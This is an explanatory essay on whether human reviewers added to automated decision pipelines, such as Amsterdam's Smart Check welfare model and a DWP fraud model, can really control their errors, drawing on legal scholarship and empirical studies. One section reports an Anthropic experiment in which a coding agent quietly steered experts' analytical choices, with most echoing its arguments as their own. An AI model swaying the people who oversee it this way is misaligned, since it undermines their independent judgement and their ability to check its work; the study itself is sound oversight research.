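# Separating people from automated decision pipelines as a way to meaningful human oversight of AI

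## Automated decision pipelines and where people stand in them

An automated decision pipeline is the sequence of steps an organisation uses to turn data about people into decisions about them. It runs from collecting the data through scoring, ranking and recommendation to the decision itself, its execution and any appeal. Welfare offices, lenders, employers and hospitals all use such pipelines. Some use machine learning, which extracts patterns from past cases. Others apply written rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based program called Avola in a Dutch municipality, where caseworkers consult a coded version of the eligibility law before they rule on a welfare claim.

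A pipeline of either kind can wrongly refuse someone. Many laws and company policies address that risk with human oversight, which in practice often means that an employee checks the output before it takes effect. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, and that the department gave the usual assurance that staff would make all the decisions. The value of such a promise depends a good deal on where in the sequence the employee stands and how much the earlier steps have already settled.

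### One application, step by step

In 2023 the city of Amsterdam piloted a model named Smart Check on incoming applications for welfare benefits. The model picked out applications for closer review because the applicant might not qualify, a choice that an employee had made until then. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, describes the route an application took.

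Smart Check began by drawing the applicant's address and housing situation from the population register, and earlier benefits, assets and income from the city's own files. No employee had yet looked at the application, but people had already shaped its treatment. Someone had chosen these sources and reduced them to 15 variables. Earlier caseworkers had also influenced it, because the city trained the model on their investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that tested the model with the city's help, noted in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that any prejudice in those investigations could pass into the model. The city admitted that its labelling of old cases left room for subjective interpretation.

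The model then calculated a risk score and labelled any application above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". Nobody weighed the individual case at this step either, although someone had chosen the threshold. That threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas the old procedure had flagged only around 7% of the people it covered, and Lighthouse Reports reached the same conclusion from the pilot's many false alarms. Investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would prove warranted barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

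The label was only a recommendation, and people handled the case from then on. An employee of the enforcement department checked whether the application merited investigation. If it did, a second enforcement employee investigated, with powers to request bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. A third employee, in the income support department, then granted, rejected or dismissed the application, subject to peer review. An application without the label went straight to income support, where an employee could still send it to enforcement for investigation. The label therefore affected how many people examined an applicant and what powers they had, but it did not decide whether the applicant received the benefit.

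Amsterdam's register entry ends at the decision, so a British pipeline is more informative about execution and appeal. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and a model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them before DWP pays any money. A claimant who is refused can ask again or appeal in the ordinary way, but there is no separate appeal route for cases in which the model played a part.

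In the same record, the DWP states that a human makes every payment decision, yet reports that requests referred to staff and then approved take a median of one day longer than requests "approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if an automatic approval does not count as a decision. Binns and Veale (2021) identified this kind of ambiguity as a general feature of multi-stage decisions in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on European data protection law. An organisation may give most people adequate human attention while fully automating decisions for others, and it is often unclear which step counts as "the decision".

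### Gates and switches

People in these positions are commonly described as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the metaphor hides more than it explains. A robot's control circuit is a loop because instructions travel back to the machinery that the sensors observe, but a welfare decision does not normally flow back to the sources of its data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, where those people stand, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect.

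Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the familiar phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" in causal terms. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process by default produces decisions without them, but they can prevent, modify or override a decision or the process itself. An older scale of automation levels, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, places the two arrangements one step apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this step is a change of kind that moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, because if the person does nothing, the process stops at level 5 but continues at level 6.

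Which position someone holds also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. If Amsterdam's process is the award of benefits, the income support employee is a gate, because no applicant gets an answer without one. If the process is the selection of people for investigation, the enforcement employee who must confirm a flag is a gate. The income support employee is then a switch, because an unflagged application is not investigated unless that employee refers it. The same person can therefore hold both positions, which Baum and Laux treat as a design problem because someone whose action the process needs in order to run is a component of it and may lack the distance to oversee it.

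In the British case, staff review only the requests flagged as high-risk, and they reject few compared with the number of advances paid. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It withholds the number of referrals, so outsiders cannot work out what share of flagged requests staff turn down.

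A switch can act at three different times. One is during the decision, when a person watches the process and can step in before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux call this synchronous, and they include batch reviews as long as no decision goes out before the review is over. The classification depends on whether the person can still intervene in that decision, regardless of how many hours pass.

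In asynchronous control, a person studies logs or audits after the decision and can change how the system will treat later cases. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness review of the advances model, is an example. Officials compared how often the model referred different groups with how often staff then confirmed fraud. The model referred some age groups more often than the comparison group, although those referrals were less often correct, and the department decided to retrain it. Retraining may help future claimants, but it does nothing for those the old version had already sent for review.

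The third possibility is to set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct but whose sensitivity a person can adjust beforehand. Amsterdam's 0.56 was also such a limit, provided that someone could look at the results and revise it. On their account, a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as ordinary design. Only the synchronous switch can help the applicant whose case is being decided. The other two change the process, so they can affect every later application.

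*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides people in a related way, by the layer of an organisation they belong to. In its hospital example, a radiologist who reads brain scans with an AI tool is part of the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is part of its oversight. The paper further splits oversight into correcting single outputs in real time, recalibrating or redesigning the system based on many cases, and enforcing legal and contractual duties. Real-time correction corresponds to the synchronous switch, and the redesign work mostly to the asynchronous one.

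### Automation bias and the unchanged pipeline

None of these positions guarantees that the person in it thinks independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. In Amsterdam, it could have led an enforcement employee to confirm a flag because the model had raised it, or an income support employee to assume that nothing was wrong because there was no flag. The second lapse would be harder to notice because no investigation would follow that could expose it.

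The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concluded in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, regardless of the operator's formal role. Therefore, even when a decision cannot take effect without a person's signature, the signing step can fail to block any decisions. Both public bodies took this danger seriously. Amsterdam wrote work instructions against excessive trust in the model and trained its staff. The DWP withholds the risk rating from the employee, does not disclose that a model generated the referral, and mixes in randomly chosen requests.

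Such measures address the reviewer. Much of the criticism of human oversight concerns what lies around the reviewer, and here it helps to be exact about what it means to leave a pipeline unchanged. An organisation adds a reviewer to an unchanged pipeline when it asks a person to check or approve the outputs and keeps everything else as it was:

- The data are the same, so the reviewer sees the records that the system collected and lacks whatever it failed to collect.
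- The options are the same. A reviewer who can only approve or decline has no way to ask for a missing document or propose a third outcome.
- The thresholds are the same, and they continue to determine which cases reach a person at all.
- The defaults are the same, so that a recommendation stands unless the reviewer does something about it.
- The targets are the same. If managers expected a certain number of decisions a day before the reviewer arrived, they still expect it.

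Few real cases match this description fully. Amsterdam's investigators could gather evidence that the model did not have, so they were not limited to the "same data". But an application reached the enforcement department only if the model had flagged it or an income support employee had sent it over, and the register entry mentions no way for employees to change the threshold if they thought the city was flagging too many people. More generally, Binns and Veale write that early automated steps can rule out later outcomes despite human input, and that attention to the final step can distract from those earlier steps. In a Jotwell review of their article, Mireille Hildebrandt gives the example of software that infers how much a customer is willing to pay. If a person then makes the final decision about insurance or housing, the European rule on automated decisions does not apply to the inference,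 although the inference may have shaped the terms offered.

### An invented example

Operators of real pipelines rarely publish enough figures to compare different ways of placing people in them. The following example therefore uses invented figures and does not describe an actual agency.

An office must approve or reject 10,000 applications. Of these, 8,000 are routine and 2,000 are unusual, such as those from an applicant with irregular earnings or a household that fits none of the form's categories. An automated system is wrong in 2% of the routine cases and 17% of the unusual ones. A caseworker who decides without the system's help is wrong in 10% of cases of either kind.

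| Kind of application | Number | Machine wrong | Unaided caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 800 (10%) |
| Unusual | 2,000 | 340 (17%) | 200 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |

A caseworker takes 12 minutes to decide a case unaided and 1 minute to approve the machine's recommendation. For 10,000 cases, deciding each one unaided would therefore take 2,000 hours, while approving every recommendation would take about 167.

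The machine makes fewer errors than the caseworker overall, and far fewer on routine cases, so an office that switched it off would double its errors. The caseworker makes fewer errors on unusual cases, which are a fifth of the applications but account for about two thirds of the machine's mistakes, so this is where a person can contribute most. A caseworker who spends twelve minutes on a case might catch many of those mistakes, but how many depends on how often the caseworker and the machine get the same application wrong, which the table doesn't show. The 10% error rate is for someone deciding afresh and cannot be assumed to apply to a reviewer with one minute per case.

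If an organisation adds a person to a pipeline but changes nothing else, can that person reliably prevent or correct the pipeline's wrong decisions? Or does real control require structural separation, where roles, information or routes are arranged so that the person's judgement does not pass through the pipeline they have to check or replace?

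## The argument that a reviewer added to an unchanged pipeline has little control

Critics of human oversight write in law journals, computer science papers and studies of industrial accidents, and few of them set out the whole case. Assembled from their work, the argument has five premises:

1. Choices that designers and managers make before the review settle which cases, facts and options the reviewer sees.
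2. The reviewer judges each case through the system's own score or summary.
3. Time limits, targets and the effort of disagreeing favour approval.
4. The reviewer can change a single case but not the system.
5. The reviewer's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails.

According to this argument, a reviewer added to an unchanged pipeline cannot reliably prevent or correct wrong decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, comes closest to making the full argument. Green surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and papers about contested risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted decisions based "solely" on automation, fourteen required human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful", none of which defined the word. Green argues that people cannot do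 the checking these policies require, and that the policies therefore make algorithms look respectable when nobody has fixed them.

### Choices that come before the review

An institution can redefine a question long before anyone answers it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives examples in which an institution replaces a person's need with a predicted cost and their merit with a score. A reviewer can check whether the predicted cost is accurate without asking whether cost is a good measure of need.

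*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the point precise by using oracle machines, which are programs that pause at certain points to take an answer from outside, in this case from a person. A question to the person counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. If the program includes no real questions, its output depends on the input alone, and the person can only let it through or stop it. If it includes one and returns the answer as its output, the person acts at the end. If it includes several, the person helps to shape the result. For example, a route planner could offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about timing, stops and types of road. A careful driver can do more to improve the route under the last design than under the first, but the designer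 has already decided which one the driver will have.

One could object that officials lacked control before computers too. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, and no algorithm is involved. The caseworker who was free to weigh everything, with whom today's reviewer is compared, may never have existed. This is a good reason to doubt that removing the machine would restore control, but it doesn't give the reviewer more control. If forms and targets kept the old clerk from correcting an unfair refusal, they will hold back the new reviewer too.

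Narrowing a person's options can also improve their decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software greyed out none, two, four or five of the six possible actions. People with only one action left made better decisions than people with more. But the simulated software never removed the right action when there was one, so the experiment shows what restriction does when the designers already know the right action. Participants could also reject every action, as a person whose only remaining option is wrong would have to do, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

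### Judging through the system's summary

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the nature of the decision changes. A reviewer who receives a score and the data fields that produced it works from the same reduced description of the person as the model. Suppose an employer's return lists one payment twice. The model overstates the applicant's income, and so does a reviewer who checks the model against that return. The reviewer and the model then make correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

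A score can also change what the reviewer pays attention to, and Green notes that people often don't realise it. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, shows the difficulty this creates for courts. The judges allowed sentencing courts to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. They upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and judges have no reason to use one if they may do so only when they would have reached the same result independently.

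Experienced staff often know things that are not in the file. A caseworker may know that a local employer always pays late, or may remember the family from an earlier claim. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a screening tool. This is an exception to the premise because the caseworker has evidence that did not come through the pipeline. An unchanged pipeline does not supply such evidence. Long-serving staff in a small office will probably have plenty of it, while staff in a centre that reviews claims from a whole country will probably have very little. This knowledge may also decline over time, since people gain much of it by doing the work that has been automated.

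### Time, targets and the price of disagreement

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats rubber-stamping as a failure of the organisation as much as of the individual. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently.

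In the invented benefits office, managers who budget one minute per approval can expect sixty decisions an hour, but a caseworker can decide only five doubtful cases from scratch in that time. Some agencies also require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. These rules may prevent careless overrides, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate them. But agreeing requires neither a justification nor approval, so an unsure reviewer has a reason to agree.

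According to Green, American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead. So the pressure on reviewers does not always favour the machine, and the premise should be that working conditions favour whichever answer causes the reviewer the least trouble. For a judge that may well be detention, because a released defendant who commits a crime attracts more attention than one who was jailed needlessly. The revised premise still supports the conclusion that the reviewer has little control. Control requires the reviewer to disagree when the machine is wrong, and neither the caseworker's quota nor the judge's fear of criticism depends on whether the machine is wrong.

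An organisation can even out the burdens of agreeing and disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, that managers keep workloads low enough for deliberation, and that someone audit a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed. These measures are sensible, but an office that adopted them would have changed its pipeline.

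### One case at a time

Even a reviewer who finds an error and has time to correct it leaves its cause in place. In the invented office, after a caseworker corrects the decision for one applicant with irregular earnings, the next unusual applicant still faces the same 17% risk of a wrong decision. Green concludes from this that if policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they count on frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

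Still, a veto can matter even if people rarely use it. Chiodo and colleagues prefer designs that involve people more deeply, yet they call the power to stop a process "a crucial safety role". One refusal to act on a false match could spare an innocent person an arrest. Designers might also be more careful if they know someone can refuse.

The value of a veto depends on what happens after the process stops. A police officer who declines to make a wrongful arrest leaves an innocent person free, but a caseworker who blocks a wrongful refusal without the power to grant the benefit still leaves the applicant without money. Vetoes affect the system's designers only if someone counts them and someone with authority over the system responds. An office that merely adds a reviewer has arranged neither. The objection therefore holds for rare, drastic actions that are safe to halt, but is much weaker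 for a pipeline that produces thousands of routine decisions.

### Appearance and blame

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between having meaningful influence over a decision and appearing to have it, which people tend to confuse.

| | A person has influence | No person has influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No person appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

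A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep for its familiar look or sound after it has lost its function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The clerk at the registration office is "skeuomorphic". Expensify, an expenses app, had the opposite mismatch, advertising automatic scanning while paid workers read some of the receipts. Either mismatch misleads the people affected about how to contest a decision and makes it harder for the public to debate whether it wants the decision automated.

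Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for using the appearance of human involvement to make a system look better. They think the phrase "human in the loop" is probably humanwashing if the human has no evident effect on the decisions. Laws that exempt decisions involving a human add a motive for humanwashing. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) describes "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

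Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. Green reports that the agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, and answered criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. Together, these statements let the agency take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and use staff review to excuse its faults. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, and the agency may have sincerely believed both statements.

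Some people defend adding a reviewer because it gives the applicant a named person to talk to. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues take this seriously, and mention patients who want to hear a grave prognosis from a human being. This is a reason to have a person explain decisions, but it doesn't show that the person controls them. An applicant who pleads with someone powerless may lose time needed for a real appeal. An organisation could keep the human contact and avoid this harm by stating plainly what the reviewer can and cannot change.

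The same visibility exposes the employee to blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

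According to Chiodo and colleagues, investigators found that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine for long periods and take over at the last moment, which people are known to do badly.

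Green describes a similar reaction in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to medicine and gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about drugs.

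However, the operator does not always get the blame. Elish herself cites the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish also limits her claim to public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and does not analyse legal liability.

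Experiments on blame have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 participants considered a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The experiments support the premise only indirectly, because the scenarios were imaginary and involved teammates rather than reviewers.

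The reviewer runs a serious risk of being blamed, particularly after a sudden and public failure, though blame is not certain. The reviewer may not even see the decision as their own. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had a choice.

### The most conscientious reviewer imaginable

We can test whether much of this problem comes from ordinary human weakness, which better recruitment could cure, by imagining the most conscientious reviewer possible. She never tires, knows both the law and the software, trusts each output exactly as much as it deserves, and does not mind annoying her manager. This gives her the "almost superhuman capacities" that Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), accuse EU lawmakers of presuming in the people who oversee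 AI.

Return to the invented office, where the machine makes 500 wrong decisions, and add some further invented figures. Suppose that 400 of the errors reach the reviewer, because the office now releases some decisions without review. In 200 of those, the file contains some sign of the mistake. In 150 of those, one of the options open to her would put it right. The highest catch rate she can achieve, meaning the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, is therefore:

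share that reach her × share of those that show in the file × share of those she can fix = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30

She can get closer to 30% by being diligent, but she cannot exceed it, because other people control all three factors. She would notice that some files seemed incomplete, but she could not find out what was missing without the power to request documents.

Her independence of mind would help with the 150 errors that she can both see and fix, because she wouldn't defer to the score or avoid the paperwork as an ordinary reviewer might. But she doesn't know in advance which files contain the errors. If she needs the full twelve minutes per file to find them, she can examine only one file in twelve in the time the office allows, and she will correct about 13 of the 150 while the other applicants wait. To correct them all, she would need twelve times as long, and her manager would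 have to decide whether to allow that.

The machine would go on making the same mistakes the following month. She would write an excellent memo about them, but the outcome would depend on whether anyone had to read it. Her reputation would make the system look more trustworthy than an ordinary reviewer could, and her signature would be on the 350 errors she could not have corrected, or at least on those that reached her. Better character solves the problems of deference and timidity, but almost all of the rest of the argument still holds because it concerns the organisation around her.

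### Better support or a separate position

If all five premises hold, adding a reviewer to an unchanged pipeline does not give anyone reliable control over its errors. This conclusion does not depend on the premise about appearance and blame, which supports a further claim that an ineffective reviewer can be worse than none, because the public relaxes and managers escape scrutiny. The argument does not show that people would decide better without the machine. In the invented office, switching it off doubled the errors, and the Verfassungsblog article warns against trusting flawed practices simply because humans carry them out.

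The argument also leaves the remedy open. One option is to keep the reviewer and give them more time, better information and more authority. Green considers how far such changes can improve oversight an open empirical question, but is pessimistic. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions, which is harder than making them. Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard.

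Chiodo and colleagues also warn against "bolting-on" people to existing workflows, but they would involve the person more in the pipeline, with real questions to answer at many stages. This would give the reviewer more options and show more of how the machine reached its result. They accept that it would also make responsibility harder to assign, because human and machine contributions would be harder to tell apart. Structural separation instead lets the person reach a judgement independently of the machine.

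The two remedies address different premises. Giving the reviewer more time, wider options and real authority would deal with much of what makes their position weak, but the reviewer and the machine could still make the same mistake when both rely on the same record. To prevent that, the reviewer needs evidence from another source, and an office that provides it has already begun to separate the reviewer from the machine.

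## What experiments and case records show about reviewers

If the argument against added reviewers is right, people who see a machine's output before they decide will let many of its errors through. Researchers have tested this in laboratories, hospitals and a county court. A fair test has to count both the errors reviewers miss and the correct outputs they overrule, because a reviewer who rejects outputs freely will catch more errors but also create new ones.

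### Risk scores and pooled experiments

Some of the early experiments concerned criminal courts. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited more than 500 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants read only a short profile of each defendant, while others also saw a score from a statistical model. People who saw the score made better predictions than those who did not, but worse predictions than the model alone, so on balance their departures from the score made predictions worse. They could not tell how accurate the model was or how accurate they were themselves. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

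In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted strangers' maths test results from short personal profiles, with a recommendation from either a statistical model or other people. Students who could adjust a recommendation were less likely to do so when its error was large than when it was small, and their adjustments to the worst recommendations tended to be smaller. This is more worrying than a low rate of correction would be, because oversight exists mainly to catch large errors. The profiles gave the students little information, though, so a badly wrong recommendation may have looked as plausible as a good one. Being able to adjust also made students 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm over human advice, and more confident in their predictions, although their adjustments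 reduced accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. In nearly all of them, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, as an added reviewer would. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

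| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the human alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where the human alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |

In a decision task, a person chooses among set options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The estimate for creation tasks rests on about a tenth of the results, and its margin of error includes zero. Reviewing a benefit claim is a decision task, the kind of task on which the combination did worse.

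Wilson and colleagues infer from these results that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, because adding a person reduces accuracy once the machine is better than the person. Even when the combination is less accurate than the machine alone, it can still be better than what the organisation had before, and the last row of the table suggests that it usually is. More narrowly, the results suggest that reviewers tend to reduce accuracy when the machine is better than they are and improve it when the machine is worse. In the invented benefits office, the same caseworker would make decisions on routine applications less accurate and possibly make those on unusual ones more accurate.

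### A randomised trial in a county court

Online recruits are a poor substitute for judges, who hear lawyers argue and have to live with their decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether the judge received a defendant's Public Safety Assessment, a score for the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed almost 1,900 first arrests and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) returned to the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score.

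This is nearly the opposite of what Green and Chen found. The trial covers one county, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, so the accuracy estimates depend on statistical assumptions. Still, it took place in a real court, where the human did not simply defer to the machine and where deferring would have been a mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) suggest why results differ so much between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they found that 90% of bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it did not have. This fits the earlier point about caseworkers who know something that is not in the file. Giving every judge the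 same power to override will therefore produce a few good reviewers and many bad ones, unless the court can find out what information the good ones use.

### Radiologists and blood clots

Most experiments last about an hour, but reviewers work with the same system for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system who read 117,063 chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites introduced software that marks each scan as showing a clot or not. Scans marked positive move to the top of the queue, with an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious region.

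These radiologists were in a much stronger position than the reviewer in the argument. They had the whole scan, not just the machine's summary, and they had the authority to write whatever diagnosis they believed. For the typical radiologist, the alert almost always arrived after they had opened the scan.

The reviewers agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of positive results in the first year and 12 or 13% in the second, and the rate stayed roughly the same after that. They disagreed with 2 to 3% of negative results throughout.

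The fall could reflect automation bias, or it could reflect learning, if radiologists found that the flags they had doubted were usually right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot separate the two, and they add that fear of liability for a missed clot may have encouraged agreement. Some of their other figures are reassuring, but only weakly. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the software arrived, and patients' death rates hardly changed. But the software disagreed with the radiologist on only about 3% of scans, so even serious errors on those scans might not show up in the averages.

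By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the software's positive flags, but this is weaker evidence of deference than it seems. The median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, and the software flagged about one in ten, or perhaps seven a year. Someone who examined every scan carefully could easily accept seven correct flags in a row. The most sceptical radiologists rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. These were not necessarily the same people each year, but the rebound is evidence against the idea that everyone drifts steadily towards deference.

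Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the software's alerts to see its evidence agreed with 91% of its flags. Those who hovered over very few, or over almost half, agreed with 81%. The low group may have ignored the software and the high group may have checked it closely, so the same rate of agreement could reflect either habit.

When patients were scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag, the radiologist and the software both found a clot on the later scan in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. These results suggest that some of the rejected flags may well have been correct. But few patients had a second scan, those who did were probably not typical, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

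### Experts who took the machine's side

A radiologist's question has a factual answer, but much professional work involves choices on which competent people differ. In such work, a reviewer's contribution is even harder to identify. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin examined this question at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

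Each participant had to make four analytical choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. According to Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade press article *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

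In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but its four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

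When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants recalled most of their decisions correctly, so they were not confused about what they had done. Their reasons were good, but they would probably not have given them if the coin had landed the other way.

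The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older parallel, an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

The Anthropic experiment has some weaknesses. Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 against 50. The specialists also worked with the agent throughout, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished output. And since neither option was wrong, the results don't show anyone missing an error. The experiment does weaken a common kind of evidence for oversight. Many organisations ask reviewers to write down their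 reasons, but reviewers can give sensible reasons even when the machine has made nearly every choice.

### Three administrative records

Figures from working pipelines have no control group, but they show conditions that few experimenters would impose. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for. A Cigna doctor then signed off the mismatches as denials. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported from internal documents that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

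Cigna disputed the report and said the program speeds up payment for routine procedures and runs only after treatment. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The record does not show how many denials were wrong. But nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not reviewing individual cases.

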